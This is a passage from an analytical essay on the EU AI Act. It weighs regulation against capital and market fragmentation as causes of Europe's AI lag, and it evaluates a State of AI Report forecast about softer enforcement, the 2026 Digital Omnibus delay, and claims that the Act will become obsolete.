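The main disagreement is whether regulation is a major cause of Europe's lag or a minor one compared with capital, energy and fragmented markets. Benaich's figures mostly support the second view, at least for building large models. In the 2026 letter he puts the planned capital spending of four American cloud companies at about $733 billion for the year. The EU's initial contribution to its "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, is €1 billion. He warns that these are different measures, because the wider plan seeks up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money. But even €30 billion would be about a twentieth of the four companies' planned spending for the year.

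The previous edition also showed the EU behind the United States in AI. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025) cites it as reporting that private investment in AI was $109 billion in the United States and $8 billion in the EU, and that the United States had 17 times the EU's AI supercomputing capacity.

Investment figures alone can't settle the matter, because strict rules might be keeping investors away, as some of Hacker's interviewees thought. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, defends European regulation but concedes that its reputation deters entrepreneurs and investors "before ideas even reach the drawing board". But this is a weak explanation for the whole gap, because Benaich's main example of European decline, the sale of DeepMind to Google in 2014, came seven years before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

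China complicates both sides' arguments, because neither private capital nor light regulation fully explains its success in open models. Its developers led the world in these models, although the country attracted only $5 billion of private AI investment in the 2025 edition's figures, less than the EU. That figure leaves out state support. The 2024 deck describes how Chinese labs must test their models on tens of thousands of questions before release, to check that the models refuse the ones they are supposed to.

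Europe is much closer to the United States in using AI than in building it. According to the EIB's *European firms show resilience, invest in green transition and match US companies* (2025), 37% of EU firms use generative AI, against 36% of American ones. These figures aren't comparable with Eurostat's, which come from a different survey. American firms use AI more widely, with 81% of adopters using it in more than two activities, compared with 55% in Europe. The similar adoption rates would be hard to explain if European rules made AI too risky for most companies to use. The rules could still partly explain why European firms use AI in fewer activities, since a company might use it for routine writing but avoid it in high-risk areas such as hiring.

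#### The case for leaving the Act alone

Defenders of the Act argue that its critics want to cut the wrong red tape. In *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* (2025), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, and Sten Tamkivi, a partner at the venture firm Plural, compare starting a company in Estonia and Belgium. In Estonia it takes ten minutes online and costs about €200. In Belgium the notary alone costs over €1,000, and the process can take weeks. A start-up faces different administrative requirements each time it expands to another EU country.

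By contrast, they write, only about ten companies in the world build models covered by the Act's safety and security rules, and all of them can afford to comply. This argument is more persuasive coming from Tamkivi because he, like Benaich, invests in European start-ups and would benefit from lighter rules.

Other evidence supports them on fragmentation. The EIB found that 62% of firms consider the EU market for their main product fragmented, and Reuters' *EU firms coping well with US tariffs, face obstacles within bloc* (2026) attributes firms' problems selling inside the bloc to fragmented rules. Three quarters of European firms told the bank that energy costs were an obstacle to investment. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* accepts that there is "something to" the complaint about the AI Act, but gives more weight to scarce capital, scarce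 skills and a single market that exists mainly on paper.

Much of this is still regulation, such as national company law and planning permission. Benaich could reasonably say that these rules prove his broader point about Europe, though they don't show that the AI Act is at fault.

Uuk and Tamkivi also leave out the rules for high-risk systems, the part of the Act that matters most to small companies, such as a start-up that sells recruitment software. They discuss the rules for the largest models instead.

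#### The case for repeal

Garicano bases his case on those rules. He imagines a start-up that has built an AI tutor and lists 14 duties it would face, including a quality management system and registration in an EU database on top of the basic requirements for high-risk systems. The costs are largely fixed, so Microsoft can bear them easily, but a new company may not be able to. He adds that the Act is strictest where AI could be most valuable, in systems that make decisions about people, and lightest on tasks such as filtering spam. He compares this to classifying home appliances as high-risk in the early days of electricity.

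Some of his details are wrong or misleading. His list includes an EU representative, but a European start-up doesn't need one because the requirement is for developers based elsewhere. The start-up could assess an AI tutor itself, without a certificate from an outside body, and the school would normally assess the effects on fundamental rights. Fines for start-ups are capped at the lower of two ceilings, but he gives the higher. He also says that two people would have to check the decisions of an AI bank teller that uses biometrics. That rule covers systems that identify unknown people at a distance, and the Act exempts systems that only confirm a customer's identity.

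The corrected list is still long for a company with five employees, and the argument about fixed costs still holds. It is stronger than any argument in Cutler's essay because it depends on what the law requires, and would apply even if every company understood the law perfectly.

Meyers stands between the two camps. He thinks most AI uses will face few obligations and that factors other than regulation matter much more to Europe's weak growth. He worries most that the Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list. If an investor funds a product that is not on the list and the Commission adds it later, that could ruin the business. He therefore wants the Commission to be cautious about extending the law and to publish guidance on when it might do so.

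## Two forecasts about the Act and what happened

Two predictions from Benaich's publications can now be checked. The 2024 deck predicted that the EU would apply the Act more gently than people expected, and Cutler's 2025 essay predicted that the rules would be out of date before they all took effect.

### The forecast of October 2024

The fourth of ten forecasts on slide 205 is that early implementation of the EU AI Act will end up "softer than anticipated" after lawmakers "worry they've overreached". Benaich and Chalmers signed the deck together, so either may have written it. It is the only forecast that names the Act among the 78 in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists every forecast since 2018.

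The State of AI Report (2026) says on its accuracy page that its forecasts will have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". This forecast has only the deadline, and it doesn't specify who had anticipated what, so almost any sign of leniency could count in its favour.

### From the first bans to the AI Office's powers

The bans applied on schedule from 2 February 2025. According to Cutler's notes, the Commission issued its guidelines on them two days later, so companies initially had to comply without that guidance.

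The code of practice came next. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't explain how, and the code provides the detail. AI Safety Newsletter's *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the code's publication to 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties on models began. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counted 40 measures, five of them on copyright.

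Most large developers signed the Code of Practice, but Meta refused. News From The States lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Mistral, which had lobbied against binding rules for models two years earlier. Google warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported.

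Meta still has the same legal duties as the others. But *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The duties on models began on time, on 2 August 2025. Member states had to name their national authorities by the same date. Each country needed at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, and one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify high-risk systems (DLA Piper, 2025).

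Most governments were late in implementing the Act. In his October 2025 letter launching that year's State of AI Report (Air Street Press, 2025), Benaich wrote that the Act was "wobbling" and that "only 3 states are compliant". According to a newsletter's summary, *State of AI Report 2025* (Creators AI, 2025), the report itself made a narrower claim, that 3 of the 27 member states had designated oversight authorities. Designating these authorities is only one of a government's duties under the Act, so "compliant" overstates what the figure measures.

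Other counts support the general point:

- A week before the deadline, most states were behind schedule, and many had announced nothing or had not yet put their choice into law (*Who Oversees AI in the EU?*).
- In September 2025, a comparison of 18 countries appeared under the title Cullen International's *Only a few countries have designated AI Act enforcement authorities* (2025).
- The Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore gave a much higher figure about a year after the Act's launch, reporting that fourteen countries had notified their authorities.

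The figures of three and fourteen may measure different things, since a government can tell Brussels which authority it has chosen before its parliament gives that authority any powers.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which put the high-risk deadline in doubt (Taylor Wessing, *2026 the year AI grows up*, 2025). Parliament and the Council agreed on a postponement in May 2026 (Kerr-Shaw, Simon and colleagues, *AI Act State of Play*, 2026), and the amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The rules for listed uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The bans, the duties on models and the transparency duties kept their original schedule (Software Improvement Group, *A comprehensive EU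 AI Act Summary*, 2026).

On 2 August 2026, new disclosure rules for chatbots and AI-generated content took effect, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model developers. It can now ask them for information or access to their models. As of 28 August, less than four weeks later, it had not pursued any company, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

### Whether "partial" was a fair grade

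The report's online scorecard lists the forecast as "Partial": "Commission phasing obligations, leaning on a voluntary GPAI [general-purpose AI] Code first." In his 2025 letter, Benaich scored the ten forecasts from 2024 at 5 out of 10, and this one was not among the five hits.

The stated reason is weak. Lawmakers had written the phases into the Act, and slide 156 of the 2024 deck described staged enforcement. The Act also required a code of practice, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out. Anyone who had read the law in October 2024 would have anticipated both, so neither is evidence that implementation was softer than anticipated.

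Better evidence was available by the time of the grading. In July 2025, Stratfor's *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act* predicted that pressure from inside the EU and from the United States would probably force a delay or an amendment. Benaich's letter also mentioned growing pressure for a pause. But when the 2025 edition came out on 9 October, the EU had not moved any of the Act's dates or removed any of its duties. The missing national authorities did weaken enforcement, but slow governments explain their absence more simply than lawmakers' regrets do. Grading the prediction as a miss would have been easier to defend.

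The Commission proposed the Omnibus six weeks later. Whether the grade would stand today depends on what "softer" means.

If the forecast means later dates, it was right about the high-risk rules and wrong about the bans and the duties on models. But the high-risk delay came too late to count under the report's method, which gives each forecast one year. The report's accuracy page says this limit "punishes calls that are early, and it should".

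If it means lighter duties, the forecast was mostly wrong. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* says the proposal would delete some provisions and delay others, but critics of the Act wanted much more. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), which argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and complains that Brussels has only gained time. Companies that welcomed the delay still expect the rules to take effect. In comments collected by the software industry group BSA (2026), a policy director at Workday, which sells personnel software, told businesses to keep preparing.

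The forecast of restrained enforcement is harder to judge. The original timetable already included a year in which the Commission could not fine model developers, so that year doesn't count as new leniency. Four weeks without a case in August 2026 also prove little. The best evidence for the forecast is that signatories of the code could expect gentler treatment, but nobody will know how much gentler until the AI Office opens a case.

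Benaich and Chalmers also predicted a motive, that lawmakers would worry they had overreached. Some evidence supports this. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) attributes the Omnibus to concerns among industry and policymakers about implementation and competitiveness. According to Fudan University, the Council in March 2026 presented simplification as a response to two reports on Europe's economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Both reports came out before October 2024, so Benaich and Chalmers were extending a trend they could already see.

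But a lawmaker who didn't think the Act went too far could also vote for the delay, because the technical standards that companies need to show they comply weren't ready. Workday supported the new date for that reason.

Without the one-year limit, "partial" would be the right grade today, and the Omnibus justifies it much better than the reason given on the scorecard.

### What the delay costs people the Act protects

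Critics on the other side think the Omnibus went too far. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic* summarises an analysis that calls it a significant threat to the Act, attributes it to lobbying by large technology companies, and warns that a planned review of the EU's digital laws could lead to more deregulation. Its most specific criticism is that the "grandfathering" clause lets companies deploy systems early without meeting all the requirements.

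Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Suppose a company starts selling CV-sorting software in early 2027. Under the original timetable, it would have had to meet the high-risk rules from the first sale. With the later start date, it can sell the software without meeting them, and may never have to if it doesn't change the design significantly.

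The exemption has limits. Few software companies leave a product unchanged for years, and privacy and anti-discrimination law still apply to exempt software. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them. But the critics are right that the delay removes some protection, because a rejected applicant will find it harder to prove discrimination if the developer never had to keep logs or document how the system works.

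### One forecast among 69

Benaich and his co-authors have graded 69 of their own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is a 48% hit rate, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit. They define a partial as a forecast that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, and on their accuracy page they advise readers to "treat partials with appropriate suspicion". They don't identify on the scorecard which condition the AI Act forecast failed.

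Geopolitics was one of the two weakest subjects in the July 2026 audit of the first 59 forecasts, but its score comes from only four of them. The scorecard files the AI Act forecast under policy, which did better:

| Subject | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| Both together | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 55% |
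| All subjects | 59 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 59% |

Forecasts about politics therefore scored only slightly below the report's average. Regrading the AI Act forecast as a miss would lower the policy score from 67% to 58%, so these percentages are weak evidence of anyone's skill at predicting what the EU will do.

Benaich and his colleagues haven't made another forecast about the Act. It isn't in their ten predictions from 2025 or their nine from 2026, or in Benaich's 2026 launch letter, which discusses Washington's control over AI at length. In the website's summary of the 2025 edition, *State of AI Report 2025*, Benaich (2025) writes only of the "practical demands" of implementing the Act, which is milder than the wording of the letter that launched that edition.

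### Obsolete before it applies?

Cutler thought it "quite likely" that Europe's rules would be "obsolete before they're even fully enacted". The Commission proposed the Act almost two years before OpenAI released GPT-4, and Cutler counted 14 versions of ChatGPT since the proposal. He wrote that the Act was "born in a world before GPT-4" and would take effect in one "shaped by GPT-7". He guessed that less than 5% of what the EU would eventually implement existed by mid-2025, but didn't explain how he arrived at that figure.

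The chronology is right about the proposal but misleading about the law, because negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4 came out. Cutler explains the four risk tiers but doesn't describe these rules, although one of his notes cites a draft of the code of practice.

The rules for models are also among the easiest parts of the Act to update. The code isn't legislation, so revising it doesn't require a new law, and the Commission can change the computing threshold on its own. Officials may still be slow to make changes. The code went through four versions before publication, and the threshold hasn't changed since 2024.

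Cutler's argument is stronger against the high-risk rules. The Commission drafted them in 2021, and the first companies won't have to follow them until December 2027, more than six and a half years later. Public authorities have until 2030, which he compares to regulating today's smartphones by the design principles of the BlackBerry. OpenAI had reached GPT-6 by the time of Benaich's 2026 letter, so the joke about GPT-7 may turn out to be accurate.

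Some old rules still hold up, though, and requiring logs and human oversight for software that ranks job applicants makes as much sense with a 2027 model as with a 2021 one. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are a better example of what the drafters didn't foresee. The Act's tiers depend on what a system is intended to do, but an office agent might book flights in the morning and rank job applicants in the afternoon. A company that turns a general tool into a high-risk system can take on the developer's duties, which is a heavy burden for a small firm whose manager only typed a request.

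Cutler doesn't make this argument. The postponement gives the technology another sixteen months to move away from the 2021 design, but also gives the people writing the technical standards time to take agents into account.
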